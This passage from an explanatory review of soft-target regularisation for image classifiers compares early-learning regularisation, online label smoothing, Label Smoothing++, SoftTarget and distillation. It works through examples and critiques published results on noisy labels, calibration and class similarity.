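Here $p_y$ is the probability of the given label. The added term is lowest when the current prediction agrees with a confident running average. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so the average for a mislabelled image often favours its true class. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the aim as keeping the gradients from correctly labelled images large late in training and preventing the wrong labels from dominating.

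Suppose a cat is labelled "dog", the running average of its predictions is 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog, and the current prediction is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the cat logit is 0.80, which pushes the logit down. The added term contributes $-0.49\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$, the total is −0.68, so the cat logit rises despite the label.

The form of this term mattered. When Liu and colleagues used the running averages only as targets for ordinary cross-entropy, the averages eventually fitted the wrong labels and accuracy fell. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, didn't work either. In a test with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, a weak penalty left the network behaving much as it did without regularisation, and stronger penalties lowered its accuracy.

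### One target for each class

Averaging predictions over many images also gives a target that a single wrong label can't easily distort. In *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) proposed online label smoothing, which averages the network's predicted probabilities over the correctly classified images of each class during an epoch. That average becomes the soft part of the class's target in the next epoch and is weighted equally with the hard label. In the first epoch, when there is no average yet, the soft part gives every class an equal share.

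The network had trouble converging without the hard label, because nothing tied the targets to the correct class. When Zhang and colleagues took the soft part of the target from one random image of the same class instead of the class average, the error of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 rose from 25.2% to 26.2%. The averages also had to be recent, because updating them less than once per epoch made accuracy much worse.

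They also trained this ResNet with different shares of wrong labels. The table gives its test error.

| Training targets | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 26.8% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 62.1% |
| Bootstrapping, predicted probabilities | 27.3% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| Bootstrapping, top class only | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% |
| Label smoothing | 26.4% | 35.5% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
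| Online label smoothing | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.9% | 50.0% |

Bootstrapping with predicted probabilities performed almost exactly like hard labels, as the gradient would suggest. Using only the top class helped with wrong labels, since it can raise the probability of the class the network already predicts. Online label smoothing performed best throughout, and networks trained with it also fitted fewer of the wrong labels. A cat mislabelled as a dog has the same target as thousands of correctly labelled dogs, and the soft part of that target reflects the network's predictions for dogs in general. Without wrong labels, online label smoothing gave calibration errors of 1.8–2.9% for three ResNets, compared with 2.3–3.4% for label smoothing and 11.4–13.1% for hard labels.

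Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li objected in *Label Smoothing++* (2025) that the targets in online label smoothing turn back into hard labels as the network's predictions become confident. If the network matched its target exactly in every epoch, the next class average would equal that target. Mixing this average equally with the hard label would then halve the probability on the other classes each time. Chhabra and colleagues observed this collapse on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-100 it was probably far from complete, since the networks there stayed well calibrated.

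Their own method fixes the total. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class always gets 0.9, and training adjusts only how the remaining 0.1 is divided among the wrong classes. Ordinary cross-entropy would be a bad guide for this division, because it is lowest when the whole 0.1 goes to whichever wrong class the network already favours. Chhabra and colleagues therefore update the network with the usual loss and the shares with the reverse one, in which target and prediction swap places:

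$$-\sum_k p_k \log(\text{target}_k)$$

For a whole class, this is lowest when the shares are proportional to the average probabilities that the network gives to the wrong classes. So the extra probability again comes from the network's own predictions, but it can't disappear as the network grows more confident. On CIFAR-10, the learned shares for the dog class favoured cat.

Label Smoothing++ was 0.1–0.8 percentage points more accurate than online label smoothing across seven combinations of network and image dataset, tested with the same set-up. On CIFAR-10, much of its gain over hard labels came from the choice of loss. Accuracy was 80.0% with hard labels, 80.5% when the shares were learned with ordinary cross-entropy, and 81.2% when they were learned with the Label Smoothing++ loss.

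### SoftTarget regularisation

Aghajanyan's method has three steps.

1. **Burn-in.** The network trains on hard labels for $n_b$ epochs. The software then records its predicted probabilities for every training image as the starting average $\hat{Y}^0$.
2. **Averaging.** At the start of each round $t$, the network predicts all the training images again, and the new predictions $F$ update the average:

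$$\hat{Y}^t = \beta\,\hat{Y}^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,F$$

3. **Mixing.** The average and the hard label $Y$ form the target, on which the network trains for $n_t$ epochs before the next round:

$$Y_c^t = \gamma\,\hat{Y}^t + (1-\gamma)\,Y$$

Aghajanyan used $\beta = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and two epochs each for $n_b$ and $n_t$, so a run of 100 epochs has 49 rounds. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the image shows a cat.

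| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old average | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| New prediction | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| New average (0.7 × old + 0.3 × new) | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Target (half average, half label) | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With the hard label, the derivatives on the three logits would be −0.20, 0.18 and 0.02. With the new target they are −0.03, 0.03 and almost 0. Training still raises the cat logit, but the derivative on it is only about a sixth as large. If the network's prediction for "cat" reached 0.95 within the same round, that derivative would be +0.12, and training would lower the cat logit and raise the dog logit.

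With $\beta$ set to zero and no burn-in, the method is the same as bootstrapping. Aghajanyan also describes it as a kind of distillation in which the teacher is an earlier version of the same network.

### Why the burn-in is short

In a search over settings, one or two epochs worked best for $n_b$. Some burn-in is necessary because an untrained network's predictions are close to arbitrary. But the method relies on the class similarities in the early predictions, and a long burn-in lets the network overfit and lose them. Overfitting starts later with more data and more classes, so Aghajanyan suggests that a longer burn-in is safe in that case. Similarly, more epochs per round ($n_t$) let the network fit the soft targets better, but after too many it begins to overfit those as well.

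Even if the running average starts well, the burn-in predictions make up less than 3% of it after ten rounds. The "dog" class keeps its share of the target for a cat image only if the network keeps assigning probability to it.

How fast the extra probability could fade is easy to calculate for a network that fits its targets exactly. In each round, the distance between the average and the hard label would shrink by a factor of

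$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,\gamma = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85.$$

It would halve about every four rounds and fall below a thousandth of its original size before epoch 100. Real networks don't fit every target exactly, and what they learn from similar images can keep a prediction away from its label for longer. Still, SoftTarget regularisation only slows the approach to hard labels and has nothing to stop it. Soft targets can therefore end up fitting wrong labels, as the averaged targets of Liu and colleagues did.

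### When the network teaches itself its own mistakes

The same delay also slows the correction of the network's mistakes. Suppose the average prediction for a correctly labelled cat is 0.20 cat, 0.78 dog and 0.02 ship. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the target is 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. If the network predicts 0.20 for cat, the derivative on the cat logit is −0.40 instead of −0.80, so the correction starts at half strength. It stops when the prediction reaches 0.60, until the next round updates the average. In the meantime, the target trains the network to give dog a probability of 0.39, and that prediction then enters the next average.

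The hard label limits how much the network's mistakes can change the target. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the labelled class always gets at least half of the probability, so the network can't overturn a label, whether it is correct or wrong. If a cat is labelled "dog" and the average prediction is 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, the target is still 0.55 for dog. A larger $\gamma$ would let the network correct more wrong labels but also override more correct ones. The best setting depends on whether the network or the labels are more often right, and the labels are more often right early in training on a clean dataset.

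Distillation avoids the loop because the teacher's predictions don't depend on the student's. Ren and colleagues used this in a method called Filter-KD. A network trains on hard labels as usual while the software keeps a running average of its predictions for each image. A new network of the same design then trains on those averages. The new network can still learn a mistake in the averages, but the mistake can't grow from one round to the next. The method requires a second training run and a table with one entry per image and class.

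### Do better targets make better networks?

All these methods assume that some soft targets are better than hard labels. Ren and colleagues propose that a network generalises better the closer its targets are to the true class distribution $p^*$. If an image is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, the ideal target has those same probabilities.

Their argument concerns how well the training loss estimates the loss on new data. Let $L$ list the losses that a network $f$ would incur on an image under each possible label. The true expected loss $R$ averages $p^* \cdot L$ over all images. Training instead averages $p_{\text{tar}} \cdot L$ over $N$ images, where $p_{\text{tar}}$ is the target, which gives $R_{\text{tar}}$. The expected squared difference has two parts, the variance of the estimate and the square of its average error. The average error is the mean of $(p_{\text{tar}}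 - p^*) \cdot L$. If no single loss exceeds $\ell_{\max}$, the length of the vector $L$ is at most $\sqrt{K}\,\ell_{\max}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R_{\text{tar}} - R)^2\bigr] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\text{Var}\bigl[p_{\text{tar}} \cdot L\bigr] + \ell_{\max}^2 K\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_{\text{tar}} - p^*\rVert_2\bigr)^2.$$

The variance term shrinks as the training set grows, but the distance between the targets and $p^*$ doesn't, so for a large dataset the bound depends mostly on that distance.

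This motivates the criterion but doesn't prove it. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound applies only if something keeps the predicted probabilities away from zero. The bound also holds for a network chosen in advance, whereas training picks the network that fits these particular targets. It also overestimates the error from hard labels. If the labels are random draws from $p^*$, their errors cancel on average, so $R_{\text{tar}}$ is an unbiased estimate of $R$ even though each label may be far from $p^*$. Hard labels do make the estimate noisier. If the losses for the cat–dog image are 0.5 under "cat" and 1 under "dog", a hard label gives one or the other at random, while the ideal target gives the expected value of 0.7 every time.

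Ren and colleagues tested the criterion on their artificial Gaussian data, for which $p^*$ is known exactly. They trained a small network 200 times on 5,000 examples, using targets made by adding different amounts of random noise to $p^*$. Networks trained on targets farther from $p^*$ were reliably less accurate and worse calibrated. The targets' average distance from $p^*$ had a rank correlation of −0.930 with test accuracy and 0.895 with calibration error. But the noise can also change a target's top class, so the test doesn't show that distance is all that matters. Among the practical methods they compared, distillation from an early-stopped teacher had clearly the best accuracy, while calibration was about the same for all of them.

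The criterion also explains the limits of label smoothing. For the cat–dog image and 10 classes, the hard label "cat" is 0.57 away from $p^*$, and smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces this to 0.50. For an unmistakable cat, the hard label is correct, and smoothing moves the target 0.09 away from $p^*$. Label smoothing uses the same $\alpha$ for both images, whereas targets based on predictions can differ between them.

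On CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on targets from a teacher of the same design. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Training targets | Test accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 78.1% | 5.3% |
| Teacher's final predictions | 78.4% | 6.1% |
| Teacher's predictions at the early stopping point | 78.8% | 6.7% |
| Running average of teacher's predictions | 80.1% | 2.9% |

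The accuracies fall in the order the criterion predicts, given that early stopping brought a network's predictions closer to $p^*$ in the earlier experiments and averaging brought them closer still. The calibration errors fit the criterion less well, since the early-stopped teacher's targets gave worse calibration than hard labels. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the running average may also help for reasons other than better targets.

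The advantage was larger when some labels were wrong. On TinyImageNet, running averages raised accuracy from 57.0% to 59.3% with the original labels, and from 30.5% to 40.8% when 20% of the labels were wrong. In the CIFAR experiments, the gain shrank again when the share of wrong labels was very high, since too few of the similar images then have correct labels.

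## How do the methods compare on loss and accuracy?

Aghajanyan tested SoftTarget regularisation, dropout and batch normalisation in the same networks, alone and in combination. The paper reports each network's lowest test loss and best test accuracy at any epoch, and its test loss at the end of training. A perfect early-stopping rule based on test loss would achieve the lowest loss, so the results also show how much the other methods add to early stopping.

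### CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and dropout in three places. Each cell in the table below gives the lowest loss, final loss and best accuracy that Aghajanyan reports.

| Dropout rate | Neither method | Batch normalisation | SoftTarget | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.595 / 1.120 / 83.1% | 0.731 / 1.876 / 82.1% | 0.511 / 0.592 / 83.8% | 0.502 / 0.540 / 84.0% |
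| 0.2 | 0.518 / 0.706 / 84.8% | 0.517 / 0.855 / 86.6% | 0.450 / 0.501 / 85.4% | 0.408 / 0.410 / 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.463 / 0.543 / 85.1% | 0.452 / 0.596 / 86.5% | 0.434 / 0.478 / 86.5% | 0.403 / 0.432 / 87.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.480 / 0.550 / 83.5% | 0.487 / 0.560 / 85.5% | 0.474 / 0.488 / 84.5% | 0.489 / 0.526 / 87.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.620 / 0.714 / 73.7% | 0.677 / 0.741 / 77.2% | 0.672 / 0.695 / 77.4% | 0.721 / 0.777 / 75.6% |

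Without dropout, adding SoftTarget to batch normalisation cut the final loss from 1.876 to 0.540 and raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. But batch normalisation alone was a weak baseline, because it did worse on all three measures than the network with no regularisation. SoftTarget alone roughly halved that network's final loss and raised its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

SoftTarget helps less when a network also uses dropout. In the networks with batch normalisation, SoftTarget lowered the final loss by 1.34 without dropout, by 0.45 at a dropout rate of 0.2, and by 0.16 at 0.4. Both methods limit the late rise in loss, so their benefits overlap. The gain in accuracy fell from 1.9 points without dropout to 0.6 points at both dropout rates.

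Batch normalisation and dropout worked better together. Without SoftTarget, batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 1.0 point when there was no dropout, but raised it by 1.4 to 3.5 points at every nonzero dropout rate tested. Batch normalisation speeds up fitting, so a network with nothing to slow memorisation may overfit sooner.

At a dropout rate of 0.8, every version did badly. The final losses were only 3–15% above the lowest ones, so the main problem was underfitting. Each dropout layer passed on a fifth of its activations, and Aghajanyan attributes the higher loss to the network's reduced capacity. In the earlier linear regression example, this rate would shrink a lone input's weight to 20% of its least-squares value.

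Comparing the methods at their best dropout rates is fairer. Without SoftTarget, the best figures anywhere in the table are a lowest loss of 0.452, a final loss of 0.543 and an accuracy of 86.6%. SoftTarget with batch normalisation and a dropout rate of 0.2 reached a lowest loss of 0.408, a final loss of 0.410 and an accuracy of 87.2%. Its final loss is still about a quarter lower, but its lowest loss is only 10% lower and its accuracy is 0.6 percentage points higher.

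### MNIST and SVHN

On MNIST, Aghajanyan trained fully connected networks with three to seven hidden layers for 100 epochs. The table gives the same three measures for a shallow and a deep network, both with 256 units per layer.

| Regularisation | Three hidden layers | Seven hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 / 0.197 / 98.1% | 0.092 / 0.246 / 98.1% |
| Dropout, 0.2 | 0.079 / 0.121 / 98.5% | 0.108 / 0.215 / 97.7% |
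| Dropout, 0.5 | 0.118 / 0.155 / 98.0% | 0.216 / 0.232 / 96.8% |
| SoftTarget | 0.064 / 0.105 / 98.5% | 0.065 / 0.079 / 98.5% |
| SoftTarget and dropout, 0.2 | 0.068 / 0.092 / 99.0% | 0.083 / 0.100 / 98.3% |
| SoftTarget and dropout, 0.5 | 0.109 / 0.145 / 97.5% | 0.207 / 0.222 / 97.8% |

SoftTarget alone was best on every measure in the deep network. In the shallow network, adding light dropout to SoftTarget gave the best final loss and accuracy. Dropout at 0.5 did particularly badly in the deep network, probably in part because the layers were narrow. The same rate raised accuracy from 98.2% to 98.7% in a three-layer network with 2,048 units per layer.

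Across all nine MNIST networks in the paper, SoftTarget alone lowered the average final loss by 60%, from 0.217 to 0.086. Average accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.5%.

On SVHN, Aghajanyan used small residual networks.

| Regularisation | Lowest loss | Final loss | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 0.347 | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.298 | 0.404 | 92.1% | 91.5% |
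| SoftTarget | 0.244 | 0.244 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Both | 0.237 | 0.249 | 93.2% | 92.9% |

Batch normalisation alone again did worse than no regularisation. The paper's text compares SoftTarget with batch normalisation alone, which makes the improvement look larger. Compared with no regularisation, SoftTarget raised the best accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it kept the loss from rising after its minimum.

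### How reliable are these scores?

Aghajanyan used one random seed throughout, to give every network the same starting weights, and gave no error bars. The results therefore don't show whether the ranking would hold with different starting weights. One unregularised MNIST network, with six layers of 256 units, looks like a bad run because its lowest loss was 0.199, more than twice that of any other unregularised network. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025), the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks varied much more between seeds without batch normalisation than with it, so comparisons between Aghajanyan's networks without batch normalisation are especially uncertain.

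The paper mentions no validation set, and Aghajanyan apparently used test images both to choose the epochs and to tune the MNIST networks. This could favour SoftTarget, but the possible advantage on CIFAR-10 is limited because Aghajanyan also tuned the unregularised networks and reused SoftTarget's MNIST settings.

The length of training is also unclear. The paper states that the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 60 epochs, but gives the final loss as the loss at epoch 100. On SVHN, an "overfit configuration" trained for 100 epochs and the others for 60, but the paper doesn't specify which network this was. If it was the unregularised network, its loss had 40 more epochs to rise.

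All the networks were small, and the paper describes no data augmentation. It also doesn't compare against label smoothing, so it can't show whether a network's own past predictions make better soft targets than spreading probability equally across the classes.

### Better predictions or lower confidence?

SoftTarget changed the final loss far more than the accuracy, so much of its benefit may come from lower confidence. A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 supports this. Suppose the network with batch normalisation and no dropout still classified 82.1% of test images correctly at the end of training. Now replace all its probabilities with the same crude prediction: 0.821 for whichever class it ranks highest, and an equal share of the remainder for each of the other nine. The loss would be

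$$-0.821\log 0.821 - 0.179\log\frac{0.179}{9} = 0.86.$$

This correction changes no predicted class and ignores how confident the network was about each image, yet it lowers the loss by about 1.0, from 1.876 to about 0.86. Adding SoftTarget lowered the loss by 1.34, so lower confidence alone could have produced about three-quarters of that improvement, and a better correction could have produced more. The calculation can't explain the difference between the lowest losses, 0.731 and 0.502, because both are below 0.86.

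Comparing the losses after temperature scaling would be a better test. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that losses are comparable only when each model uses its best temperature, because otherwise the ranking can be arbitrary. They split the test images in half, choose the temperature on one half and measure the loss on the other, then swap the halves. They average the results over five random splits.

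Temperature scaling can reverse a result. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues averaged an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each test image, which made the loss worse before scaling but better after it. They also tested dropout left on at test time, averaging predictions from many random masks. Its advantage over ordinary networks became much smaller after scaling, and with three of the designs, ordinary networks matched it in most cases.

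Horowitz and Gal found that label smoothing gave a higher loss than hard labels after scaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, made the same comparison for calibration error, training 32-layer ResNets five times with each kind of label.

| Dataset | ECE, hard labels | ECE, label smoothing | ECE after scaling, hard labels | ECE after scaling, label smoothing |
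|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 1.84% | 0.72% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 0.95% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 1.35% | 1.37% |

Label smoothing was better on all three datasets before scaling but on none of them afterwards, even though Wang and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing its strength based on the calibration error on the test data. They conclude that smoothing mainly matches average confidence to average accuracy, while losing information about which images are difficult. SoftTarget might keep more of this information because its targets differ between images, but we can't tell from Aghajanyan's losses whether it does.

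### Adding regularisers one at a time

Large image classifiers normally use several regularisers at once. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added regularisers step by step to a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet. ResNets already contain batch normalisation, so the experiment doesn't test its effect. RandAugment applies a random series of transformations to each training image.

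| Change, added to all those above | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original training, 90 epochs | 79.0% |
| Smoothly falling learning rate | 79.3% |
| 350 epochs | 78.8% |
| Running average of the weights | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth | 80.6% |
| RandAugment | 81.0% |
| Dropout before the final layer | 80.7% |
| Lower weight decay | 82.2% |

Bello and colleagues found that longer training lowered accuracy at first, which they attribute to overfitting, and helped only once the regularisers were in place. Label smoothing gave the largest gain of any single regulariser, but they added it first, when the network had little other protection against overfitting. A different order could have given different gains.

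Dropout lowered accuracy until the researchers reduced weight decay. They tested this interaction separately, using images held out from the training set.

| ResNet-50 with | Usual weight decay | Lower weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No added regularisers | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| RandAugment and label smoothing | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |

Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.2 points with the usual weight decay and raised it by 0.4 points with less. Bello and colleagues explain that weight decay is a regulariser, so a network with many other regularisers needs less of it. They also cite evidence that data augmentation shrinks the weights, which duplicates part of what weight decay does.

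However, the gain from dropout is uncertain. Dropout adds only 0.3 points when each version uses its better weight decay. The figures are averages of two runs on about 25,000 images, and an accuracy near 82% on that many images has a standard error of about 0.24 points. Lowering weight decay added 1.5 points in the step-by-step experiment, but only 0.2 in the separate test of a 200-layer ResNet with the same four regularisers.

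### Gains that overlap

Label smoothing didn't have a large benefit in every training recipe. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports that label smoothing was not effective in a 300-epoch recipe when the rest of the recipe stayed fixed. In the same paper, stochastic depth helped in one recipe but not in a shorter one.

More recent experiments also show diminishing returns. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) starts from a CIFAR-10 recipe that already includes label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 or 0.3 worsened performance. Adding dropout at rates of 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference, though it could lower ordinary accuracy while slightly raising the share of images whose correct class was among the five highest-scored.

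The benefits of soft targets can also overlap with those of data augmentation. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) softened each image's label according to how strongly they had altered the image, so an image with a large part erased got a less confident target. This helped when they used a single kind of alteration, such as random erasing or added noise, but not when they used TrivialAugment, which draws on a wide range of transformations. Too much smoothing also made the networks less robust to corrupted images.

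The overlap is easiest to measure in an experiment from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025). Every network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted at random, and training was stopped early using Label Wave, a rule that needs no validation images. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so it also produces soft targets.

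| Methods used with early stopping | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8% |
| Batch normalisation and augmentation | 81.6% |
| The same, plus dropout | 83.6% |
| The same, plus mixup | 82.4% |
| The same, plus dropout and mixup | 83.7% |

Batch normalisation and augmentation together added almost 15 points, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects. On top of these, dropout alone added 2.0 points and mixup alone added 0.8. Using both added 2.1 points, less than the 2.7 expected if their gains were independent. Mixup added only 0.1 points on top of dropout, which is well within the variation between runs.

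Early stopping alone could not have matched the other methods here, because the network without them reached only 67.2% even at its best epoch.

### Gains that add up

Chhabra and colleagues combined the learned soft targets of Label Smoothing++ with four kinds of image augmentation, including mixup and RandAugment. Using label regularisation and augmentation together gave the best performance across CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST, TinyImageNet and a 100-class version of ImageNet. This differs from the result with TrivialAugment, perhaps because Label Smoothing++ conveys which classes are similar. Adaptive label smoothing mainly conveys how much an image has been altered, and a network may need this less when its training images already vary a lot.

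Combining methods may also help more when data are scarce. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a network learned to distinguish cats from trucks using only 40 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. Used alone, augmentation gave a validation accuracy of 80.6%, dropout 77.9% and weight decay 75.9%, which was lower than with no regularisation. Combining all three gave higher accuracy than any one alone, but only a few percentage points more than the unregularised network.

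Longer training can add to the benefit of regularisation, as Bello and colleagues found on ImageNet. In *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Khatti Dizabadi (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation and heavy dropout on 25,000 images. Its test accuracy rose from 79.5% after 25 epochs to 84.6% after 200. The results don't show the effect of each regulariser, because the study removed several parts at once. For example, the version without batch normalisation, dropout and fully connected layers reached 77.6% accuracy, which could be due to any of these changes. Each result also comes from a single run.

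### Settings tuned for another method

The most extensive recent comparison, *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026), tested nine regularisers separately on ten datasets, five of them image datasets, with 15 runs per method. Batch normalisation significantly improved results on three datasets and did not significantly worsen them on any. In Aghajanyan's results, however, batch normalisation alone did worse than no regularisation on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

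Opperman and colleagues found that dropout lowered the average F1 score on CIFAR-10 from 0.740 to 0.477. In Aghajanyan's experiment, moderate dropout raised accuracy on the same dataset. The difference may come from the tuning. Opperman and colleagues tuned the dropout rates separately, but they used the same learning rate and number of epochs with and without dropout. Dropout slows training, so a schedule that suits an unregularised network may end too soon for one with dropout.

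## Do trained networks keep the similarities between classes?

Loss and accuracy don't measure whether a network still scores "dog" above "ship" for a picture of a cat. Aghajanyan therefore ran a separate experiment to test the hypothesis behind SoftTarget regularisation, which is that overfitting starts when most of these similarities between classes begin to disappear.

### The covariance test

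Aghajanyan trained four versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One stopped after 10 epochs and another after 100. The other two trained for 100 epochs with either dropout at a rate of 0.2 or SoftTarget. Each network then predicted the labels of the training images. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a network's predictions for two classes on image $i$, the covariance of those classes is

$$c_{x,y} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y}).$$

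The value for a pair of classes is high when the network tends to give both classes some probability on the same images. Aghajanyan set the diagonal of the resulting 10 × 10 matrix to zero, rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, and plotted them.

After 10 epochs, cat and dog had the highest covariance of any pair. Aghajanyan interpreted this to mean that a network first learns to separate very different things, such as frogs and airplanes, and learns subtler distinctions later. The dropout network's matrix looked very similar to the SoftTarget network's. SoftTarget trains a network on its own earlier predictions, so one would expect the similarities to last. The dropout result is more interesting because dropout uses ordinary hard labels. Aghajanyan concluded that regularisation in general preserves class similarities and that they can serve as a measure of overfitting.

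The evidence for this is weak because Aghajanyan trained each version once and compared the matrices by eye. The rescaling can also hide how strong the similarities are. Suppose the ten classes are equally common, and a network confuses cats with dogs but nothing else.

| | Early in training | After fitting the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong animal | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Covariance of cat and dog | 0.032 | −0.0098 |
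| Covariance of any other pair | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Cat and dog after rescaling | 1 | 1 |
| Any other pair after rescaling | 0 | 0 |

The confusion has become 300 times weaker, but the rescaled values are the same. (If the zeros on the diagonal also count in the rescaling, which the paper leaves unclear, the later cat–dog value is 0.02.)

Using training images causes a bigger problem. With hard labels, the training loss approaches zero only if the probabilities of all the wrong classes do too. Any network that fits its labels closely must therefore lose the similarities from its predictions on training images, whether or not it gets worse on new ones. Dropout and SoftTarget both make a close fit harder, which could explain why their matrices looked alike.

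A network can retain the similarities between classes even when it gives the incorrect classes very small probabilities. Raising the softmax temperature can make those similarities visible again, as it does in distillation. Determining whether they are lost or only hidden requires looking at the logits or the penultimate layer.

### Tight clusters

Müller and colleagues did this for label smoothing. They call the final layer's weights for a class, $w_k$, the class's template. Leaving out the bias, the logit for an image with penultimate activations $x$ is

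$$x^\top w_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert w_k\rVert^2 - \lVert x - w_k\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the second usually differs little between classes, so a higher logit means the image lies closer to that class's template. Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, so it pulls each image towards the template of its own class and to an equal distance from all the others.

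Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through the three classes' templates. With hard labels, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. With label smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. This happened with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. Smoothing left accuracy the same or slightly better. On CIFAR-100, the validation images were more spread out than the training images, and some lay towards the middle of the triangle.

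The clearest example compares two similar classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, with a very different one, tench (a fish). With hard labels, the two poodle clusters lay side by side, and the poodle images varied continuously in their distance from the tench class. With label smoothing, the poodle images formed an arc at a constant distance from the tench class, so their positions no longer showed which of them were most similar to a tench.

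Aghajanyan's matrices measure a different kind of similarity, because they average over whole classes. Suppose two networks both treat cats as more like dogs than ships. The first gives "dog" a probability of 0.08 for a fluffy cat and 0.02 for a sleek one, while the second gives "dog" 0.015 and "ship" 0.009 for both cats, so only the first distinguishes between them.

### What a student can learn

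If a teacher network no longer distinguishes between images of the same class, its predictions should be less useful for distillation. Müller and colleagues first noticed this effect when they tried to reproduce Hinton's MNIST experiment, in which only the teacher trains on shifted digits.

| Teacher trained with | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
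| Label smoothing instead of dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The smoothed teacher made 8 fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits, but its student made 17 more. These are small numbers, and the smoothed teacher also lacked dropout, so smoothing may not account for the whole difference.

A larger experiment on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting, supports the same conclusion. Müller and colleagues distilled a 56-layer ResNet into an AlexNet, using only the teacher's predictions as targets. Increasing label smoothing up to $\alpha = 0.6$ made the teacher more accurate. But students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than an AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing, while students of teachers trained on hard labels did better than both.

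They also estimated how much the logits reveal about individual images. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the training set and used the difference between the airplane and dog logits. Let $f_x$ be this difference for a randomly cropped or flipped copy of image $x$, $\mu_x$ its average over several such copies, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between copies of the same image. The estimated mutual information is

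$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x\left[-\frac{(f_x-\mu_x)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} e^{-(f_x-\mu_{x'})^2/2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The estimate would be $\log 600$, or 6.4, if the logit difference identified every image exactly, and $\log 2$, or 0.69, if it revealed only whether the image was an airplane or a dog. In both networks the estimate rose quickly at first and then slowly declined, and it declined more with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above 0.69.

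The decline under hard labels fits Aghajanyan's idea that similarities fade during training. However, the estimate assumes Gaussian logit differences and covers only one pair of classes.

### Do the relations between classes survive?

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues disputed the conclusion about distillation. They averaged a ResNet-50's predictions over the images of each of 100 ImageNet classes. Smoothing made the averages less extreme, but they still showed which classes resembled each other. In their version of the poodle plot, smoothing also moved the centres of the two poodle clusters further apart. They argue that this helps a student, because the two kinds of poodle are hard to tell apart, while few networks confuse a poodle with a tench.

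To measure how much smoothing erases, they calculated the variance of the predictions within each class and averaged it over the $K$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^K \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\lVert p_i - \bar{p}_c\rVert^2$$

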